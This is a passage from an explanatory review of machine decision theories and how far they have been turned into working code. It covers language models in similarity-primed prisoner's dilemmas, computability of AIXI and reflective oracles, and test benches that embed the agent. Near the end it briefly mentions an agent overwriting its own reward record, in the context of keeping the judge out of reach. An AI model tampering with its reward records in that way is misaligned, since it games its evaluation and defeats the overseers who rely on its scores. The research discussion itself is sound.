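The learner's estimates are accurate throughout, and it tries both actions many times. It goes wrong because it treats the contents of the box as fixed when it compares actions, as CDT does. The proof that BRIAs learn to take one box does not cover this kind of predictor.

### Language models told how similar their partner is

Nobody writes a decision rule into a large language model, but people increasingly use these models to run agents that interact with other agents, often built on the same model. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested how nine models respond to information about how similar the other player is to them in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026).

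Each model played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after reading a similarity score between 0% and 100%, in steps of 10. Kundu and colleagues also tried leaving the score out and saying that it was unavailable. They collected ten answers for each decision, so the cooperation rates are approximate.

Without any mention of similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. With a similarity score, six of the nine never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, first reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. The change was sudden for DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B, and more gradual for Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20.

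Of the other three, GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, even 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in 70% of its answers. It cooperated less often at higher scores, and never at 100%. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every score.

Some of the models explained their choice with a calculation that treated the score *X* as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. Most of them assumed that it would otherwise defect. With the robots' payoffs, cooperating is then worth 2*X* and defecting 1, so cooperation is better when *X* is above 50%. A few assumed that the other player would otherwise do the opposite, which raises the threshold to 75%, as it did for the two imperfectly matched robots. The scores at which the six models reached full cooperation roughly fit these calculations.

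Kundu and colleagues had another language model classify the reasoning the players produced before answering. Getting the best result for oneself was important in every model's reasoning. The argument that similar agents will reach the same decision became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. Concern for the total payoff was rare. Models that defected at high scores, such as GPT 5.4 mini, tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice they could not affect, as CDT does.

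Their own theory generalises the calculation. Suppose everyone follows some strategy, and one player considers changing it. The standard analysis holds the others' strategies fixed, but Kundu and colleagues assume that each of the others makes the same change with probability *b*. When *b* is 0, this gives the ordinary equilibrium, and when *b* is 1, the players choose as if they were exact copies. In the two-player dilemma, any *b* above 1/2 makes cooperation the only stable result. They offer this as a description of how models behave and do not claim that it is rational.

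The models' weak point was that the source of the score made little difference to them. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from one of ten sources, including questions about morality, personality tests, problems like Newcomb's, and random coin tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised that agreement on coin tosses or dice rolls carries no information, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen 3.5 27B also cooperated in the first experiment when they knew only that a score existed.

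In a final test, the five models played each other using real similarity scores. Some came from a formula that mostly measured how often two models gave the same answer. For the rest, each model read its partner's answers and reasoning and estimated the similarity itself. Each model gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

| Questions used | Average payoff with formula | Average payoff with models' own estimates |
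|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality traits | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Problems like Newcomb's | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The last row shows how unreliable the models' own estimates can be. Their exam answers differed so much that, with the formula, they almost always defected. When they read each other's reasoning, they judged themselves similar and usually cooperated. An exam score is weak evidence of whether two models will cooperate, so it is hard to call either result correct. But if a model cooperates because of a meaningless number, anyone who can fake that number could exploit the model.

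### The programs against the five properties

The table below applies the five tests defined earlier. "Supplied" means a person put the relevant answer into the input, and "untested" means none of the experiments described here provides evidence about the property.

| Program | Self-modelling | Self-location | Computation-awareness | Sound counterfactuals | Reflective consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
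| Leike and Everitt's notebook | No; a person sets the probabilities of the agent's actions | No | No | Supplied, through the hidden state and payoffs | No; the causal agent pays to bind itself |
| Flint's solver | Supplied, through what depends on the decision | No | No | Supplied | Untested |
| *Implementing Decision Theory* | No; its "UDT" defects against a copy | Partly; a hand-written tree covers Sleeping Beauty | No | Supplied, through a prior over the agent's behaviour | Partly; "UDT" acts as it would have committed to, but only with one agent |
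| Modal agents (FairBot) | Yes, for agents written as formulas | No | No | Not needed; FairBot compares no actions | Untested |
| Aryal and colleagues' agent | Supplied; the environment receives the policy | No | No | Supplied, as a formula for how the world responds | Partly; its update preserves its plans |
| Value-based learners | No | No | No | Only where rewards do not depend on the policy | Untested |
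| Kundu and colleagues' language models | Varies; six of nine cooperate fully with a partner described as identical | Untested | Untested | Varies; some reason like CDT and some like EDT | Untested |

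## Why working code covers so little of the list

Most entries in the table above are "no", "supplied" or "untested". Four obstacles account for most of these gaps, and a faster computer would help with only some of the proposals.

| Obstacle | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| No program can compute the answer | AIXI's exact choice of action | A computable substitute |
| The computation takes too long | Comparing every policy an updateless agent could follow | A faster method |
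| Nobody has defined one of the inputs | Logical counterfactuals | A definition |
| The test cannot register the failure | A processor that overheats while planning | A test in which the agent is part of the simulated world |

### What no program can compute

Logicians rank uncomputable problems by how much outside help a program would need to solve them. The lowest level contains the problems that ordinary programs can solve. One level up, a program can use a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program will stop. On the next level, the oracle also covers programs that use the first oracle, and so on. A limit-computable quantity, whose estimates eventually settle, is one that a program with the first oracle could compute. Leike and Hutter point out that this is the highest level an ordinary program can approximate.

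| Object | Level |
|---|---|
| A logical inductor's prices on a given day | Computable |
| Nearly the best action in a known environment | Computable |
| Exactly the best action in a known environment | At worst limit computable |
| AIXI within a margin *ε*, using the changed formula | Limit computable |
| Some reflective oracles (oracles that answer questions about programs which may consult the same oracle), and agents that use them | Limit computable |
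| AIXI exactly, using the changed formula | Not computable, and possibly above limit computable |
| AIXI with Hutter's original formula and an endless future, even within *ε* | Above limit computable |

An agent that already knows its environment's probabilities has trouble computing the best action only when two actions are tied or nearly tied. AIXI also has to learn which environment it is in, and its predictions are only limit computable. Settling for a nearly best action therefore makes the first agent computable, but not AIXI.

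AIXI fails the self-modelling test because its choices are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses. Reflective oracles remove this mismatch. Suppose two robots meet at a doorway and each simulates the other before moving. The first runs the second's program, which runs the first's program, and neither ever finishes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) replaces the simulations with questions to a shared oracle. A robot might ask whether the probability that the other will go is above 0.5. The oracle answers yes if it is above 0.5 and no if it is below. If it is exactly 0.5, the oracle may answer at random.

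The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a robot asks whether it is more likely to go than to wait, and then does the less likely thing. A definite yes would make it wait and a definite no would make it go, so both answers would be false. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the robot goes half the time, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly when the two are equally likely. A robot can also find an unknown probability by asking about one threshold after another. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten questions narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width.

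An agent with such an oracle can include agents like itself among its hypotheses, so it has a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues prove that such agents can learn to play any computable game, even if they start unaware that other players exist. Each agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. The probability that its policy is nearly the best reply to the others approaches 1. These agents are limit computable with the right reflective oracle, though some others are much harder to compute.

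Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness, but a seriously limited one, because the agent still has unlimited computing power, and they do not know how it would treat its own improvement. The proofs also require every player to use the same oracle, and two robots from different companies would have no obvious way to share one. Wyeth and colleagues find this requirement hard to justify in general, but more sensible for an agent predicting itself.

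### What an unannounced answer is worth

Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent must be limit computable, because otherwise it could not guide practical research. A limit-computable theory has an *anytime algorithm*, which a user can stop at any moment to get its current guess. Many practical programs work this way, but limit computability guarantees only that the guesses eventually converge on the right answer, with no bound on how long that takes.

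Suppose the furnace hall is dangerous only if a certain program eventually stops. The robot can run the program, answering "hall" until it stops and "outside" from then on. This method changes its answer at most once and always settles on the right one. But after an hour of "hall", the robot cannot tell whether the program will run forever or stop a second later. By contrast, if the chance of overheating is computable, the robot can compute it to within 0.01 and will know when it has the answer.

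The guarantee of convergence therefore doesn't by itself help a robot with a deadline, because the algorithm would still converge if someone replaced its first trillion guesses with "hall". A chess program that improves with thinking time may also have no measure of how good its current move is, but engineers can test it on thousands of games at ten seconds a move. They trust it because of those results, and a proof of convergence would add little.

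A limit-computable theory at least gives engineers a procedure to simplify and test. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes one such agent, which explores enough that its average shortfall from the best possible result shrinks towards zero.

### Computable but too slow

An updateless agent compares whole policies. If it has *k* actions and might receive any of *n* observations, it has *k* options for each observation, so the number of policies is

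$$k \times k \times \cdots \times k = k^n$$

With 2 actions and 30 observations, there are 2³⁰ policies, or 1,073,741,824. A computer that scores a million policies a second would need 18 minutes to compare them all. With 60 observations, it would need more than 36,000 years. Longer tasks have even more policies. If the robot takes two readings in a row, each with ten possible values, and acts after each, it has to plan for 10 + 100 = 110 situations, which gives about 10³³ policies.

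Ordinary planning programs avoid this because the robot's response to "hot" usually doesn't affect what happens when the sensor reads "cool". The robot can choose the best action for each of the 30 readings separately, which takes only 60 scores. The shortcut can fail when a predictor or a copy reacts to what the robot would have done after a different reading, as in counterfactual mugging. Updateless theories were designed to solve such problems.

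Planning can be hard even for an agent that is not part of its world. Leike and Hutter cite earlier results on problems in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Known methods find the best policy fairly quickly if the agent can see the whole state, but no program can solve every such problem if part of the state is hidden and the task never ends.

The programmer whose "UDT" rule defects against its copy estimates that the solver's running time grows roughly doubly exponentially with the number of steps. The number of possible events grows exponentially with the length of the problem, and each decision typically requires another run of the simulation. If *n* steps took 2 to the power 2ⁿ operations, five steps would take about 4 billion operations and six about 2 × 10¹⁹. The programmer was trying to find out how an ideal agent would behave, not to make the solver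 fast.

Searching for proofs by trying every string of symbols is also slow, because even an alphabet of ten symbols gives 10⁵⁰ strings of length 50. Practical theorem provers search selectively and can find much longer proofs. But if an agent relies on such a prover, its choice may depend on which proof it finds first, as in the five-and-ten problem.

A logical inductor's algorithm also uses brute force to find each day's prices. With 30 statements, it may have to check each possible price list against 2³⁰ combinations of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and say logical inductors are not meant for practical use.

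### Functions nobody has defined

A faster computer would not help a programmer who does not know what to compute. An updateless agent looks simple in outline:

```
function choose(observation):
    for each policy in all_policies:
        score[policy] = 0
        for each world in possible_worlds:
            outcome = suppose(world, my_program, policy)
            score[policy] += prior(world) * utility(outcome)
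    best = the policy with the highest score
    return best[observation]
```

The programmer still has to write `suppose` and `prior`. `suppose` takes a world and works out what would happen there if the agent followed a given policy. An obvious first attempt changes every copy of the agent's program:

```
function suppose(world, my_program, policy):
    for each robot in world:
        if robot.program == my_program:
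            robot.program = policy
    return the result of running world
```

Matching programs by their text works in the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. Both programs change together, so the robot compares a payoff of 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates. But if an engineer renames one variable in the copy's program, the two texts no longer match. The robot then changes only its own policy and defects, although the copy behaves as before.

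Comparing what the programs do instead of their text would not solve the problem. No program can determine in general whether two other programs always give the same output. Even running both on the present case would never finish, because `my_program` calls `choose`, which calls `suppose` again, without end. Matching outputs is also the wrong test, because a robot with the fixed instruction "cooperate" gives the same output as a robot that reasons its way to cooperating, but would still cooperate if the reasoning robot defected.

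Existing solvers avoid the difficulty by having a person supply the answer.

The `prior` function can matter just as much. The agent discussed earlier might face either the counterfactual mugger or a predictor who pays $10,000 on heads only to agents that would refuse the mugger. If the prior probability of the mugger is *q*, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × *q* and a policy of refusing is worth $5,000 × (1 − *q*). Paying is better if *q* is above about 0.503, so the agent will pay if its programmer enters 0.51 and refuse if its programmer enters 0.50. In either case, evidence about which predictor exists will not change the agent's choice.

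### A test that contains the agent

The usual interface for testing reinforcement learning programs has the dualist assumption built into it. In outline, it is a loop:

```
observation = world.start()
while the task is not finished:
    action = agent.choose(observation)
    observation, reward = world.step(action)
```

The simulated world is paused while `agent.choose` runs, so a minute of planning takes no time there and produces no heat. Only the action passes to `world.step`, so nothing in the world can scan the agent's program or damage its memory. If the agent crashes the computer, as in Benson-Tilsen's example, `world.step` never runs and the agent receives no penalty.

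A designer can add some of these effects by hand, for example by penalizing the agent for each second of planning or by adding a variable to the world for the processor's temperature. The agent could then learn to plan less. But a high temperature would not corrupt the agent's calculations unless the designer also gave the world access to the agent's memory.

A better test bench would store the agent's program in the memory of a simulated computer inside the simulated factory:

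```
while the task is not finished:
    robot.computer.run(1000 instructions)
    robot.computer.temperature += 1
    world.advance()      # may read or change robot.computer
score = judge(world)
```

Suppose the processor starts at 40 degrees and shuts down at 80, and crossing the hall adds 20 degrees. Each planning pass through the loop adds one degree. A robot that plans for 15 passes reaches 75 degrees in the hall and gets through. After 25 passes, it would reach 85, so it shuts down before it gets across. If it goes outside instead, the extra planning does no harm. The robot's best choice therefore depends on how long it has spent choosing, which the usual loop cannot express.

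The `judge` function has to be out of the agent's reach, and it should check whether the part arrived. Then a robot that crashes gets 0, and one that overwrites its own record of rewards gains nothing.

| Property | What the bench would need |
|---|---|
| Self-modelling | Other machines that run or inspect the agent's program |
| Self-location | Identical copies, restarts and memory wipes |
| Computation-awareness | A clock that keeps running, and heat from each instruction |
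| Sound counterfactuals | Access to the agent's own source code, so that it can predict its choice |
| Reflective consistency | Permission to rewrite the stored program |

Simulating every instruction would be slow for a large program. A faster version could run the agent directly, count its instructions, and let the world pause it, copy it or alter its memory.

Results might still depend on the simulated machine. Wyeth raises this problem for agent theories in general, since the best program for one computer may not run on another. He thinks evolving robot controllers by trial and error in physics simulators approximates agent theory. But no simulator matches the real world exactly, and he thinks these methods have fallen far behind the best alternatives. A test bench would therefore be more useful for exposing failures than for finding the best possible agent.

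### Whether running code is the right measure

A theory can be useful before anyone can run it. Solomonoff's method of prediction is uncomputable, but Garrabrant and colleagues point out that machine learning now commonly uses its basic approach of consulting many predictors, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising complexity. They hope that logical induction will lead to similar methods for mathematical uncertainty. They also think that engineers who can relate their shortcuts to an ideal algorithm known to behave well will find it easier to build reliable programs.

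Wyeth proposes three standards for judging whether a theory of intelligence will be useful. First, arbitrary choices in its definition should not matter much, just as the number of symbols on a Turing machine's tape does not affect what it can compute. Second, the agent should be able to learn whatever the theory leaves unspecified. Third, the theory should have a continuous version, so that a computer can improve a program by many small adjustments, as in neural network training. Wyeth expects the third standard to be the most controversial, but he sees no sign that machine learning will stop relying on such adjustments.

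Solomonoff's method does well by these standards. AIXI does less well because a bad choice of reference computer can ruin its behaviour, although Wyeth suspects that giving it a long record of past experience would help. He finds it hard to see what a continuous version of logical induction or UDT would look like. He knows of no practical application of any policy theory, such as functional decision theory.

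Wyeth is fairly convinced that functional decision theory is correct within its domain, but he thinks that domain is narrow. The theory does better than CDT mainly when agents are simple, precise programs that someone can copy perfectly, and he expects logical connections between complex neural networks to weaken quickly once the networks differ. The domain may be wider than he suggests, because companies can run many exact copies of one neural network. But the copies receive different inputs, so it is unclear how closely their choices are connected.

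He admits that he may be biased, because he worries that the situation is hopeless if he is wrong. He also admits that he understands functional decision theory less well than AIXI. Still, he wants researchers to have a route from theory to code, in which the mathematics of five years ago becomes today's machine learning papers. Otherwise, he argues, a safety method that depends on a sophisticated decision theory will not be ready in time.

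Benson-Tilsen instead judges a formal result by how much it clarifies how to direct a reasoning process or an agent towards particular goals. For the philosophical requirements, success would mean being able to analyse an agent's design and explain accurately whether it acts for reasons its designers would endorse. The proof that value-based learners can settle only on ratifiable policies is useful in this way because it shows engineers a limitation of programs they already use, without anyone having to build a new agent.

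Trying to write the code is still a good way to find missing definitions, even if the program runs slowly. Flint and the programmer of the tree-based solver both discovered gaps this way.

Lack of attention may be another reason for the shortage of code. Wyeth and Hutter say the most direct ways of adapting AIXI to embedded agency seem "seriously neglected". The work on reflective oracles received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, but one grant is too little evidence to judge whether funding is scarce.

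Benson-Tilsen thinks it plausible that designers can build capable, aligned systems without the theory, in which case more attention to it would be of little value. Even if they do need the theory, he says, they might first want to establish more clearly that they do.
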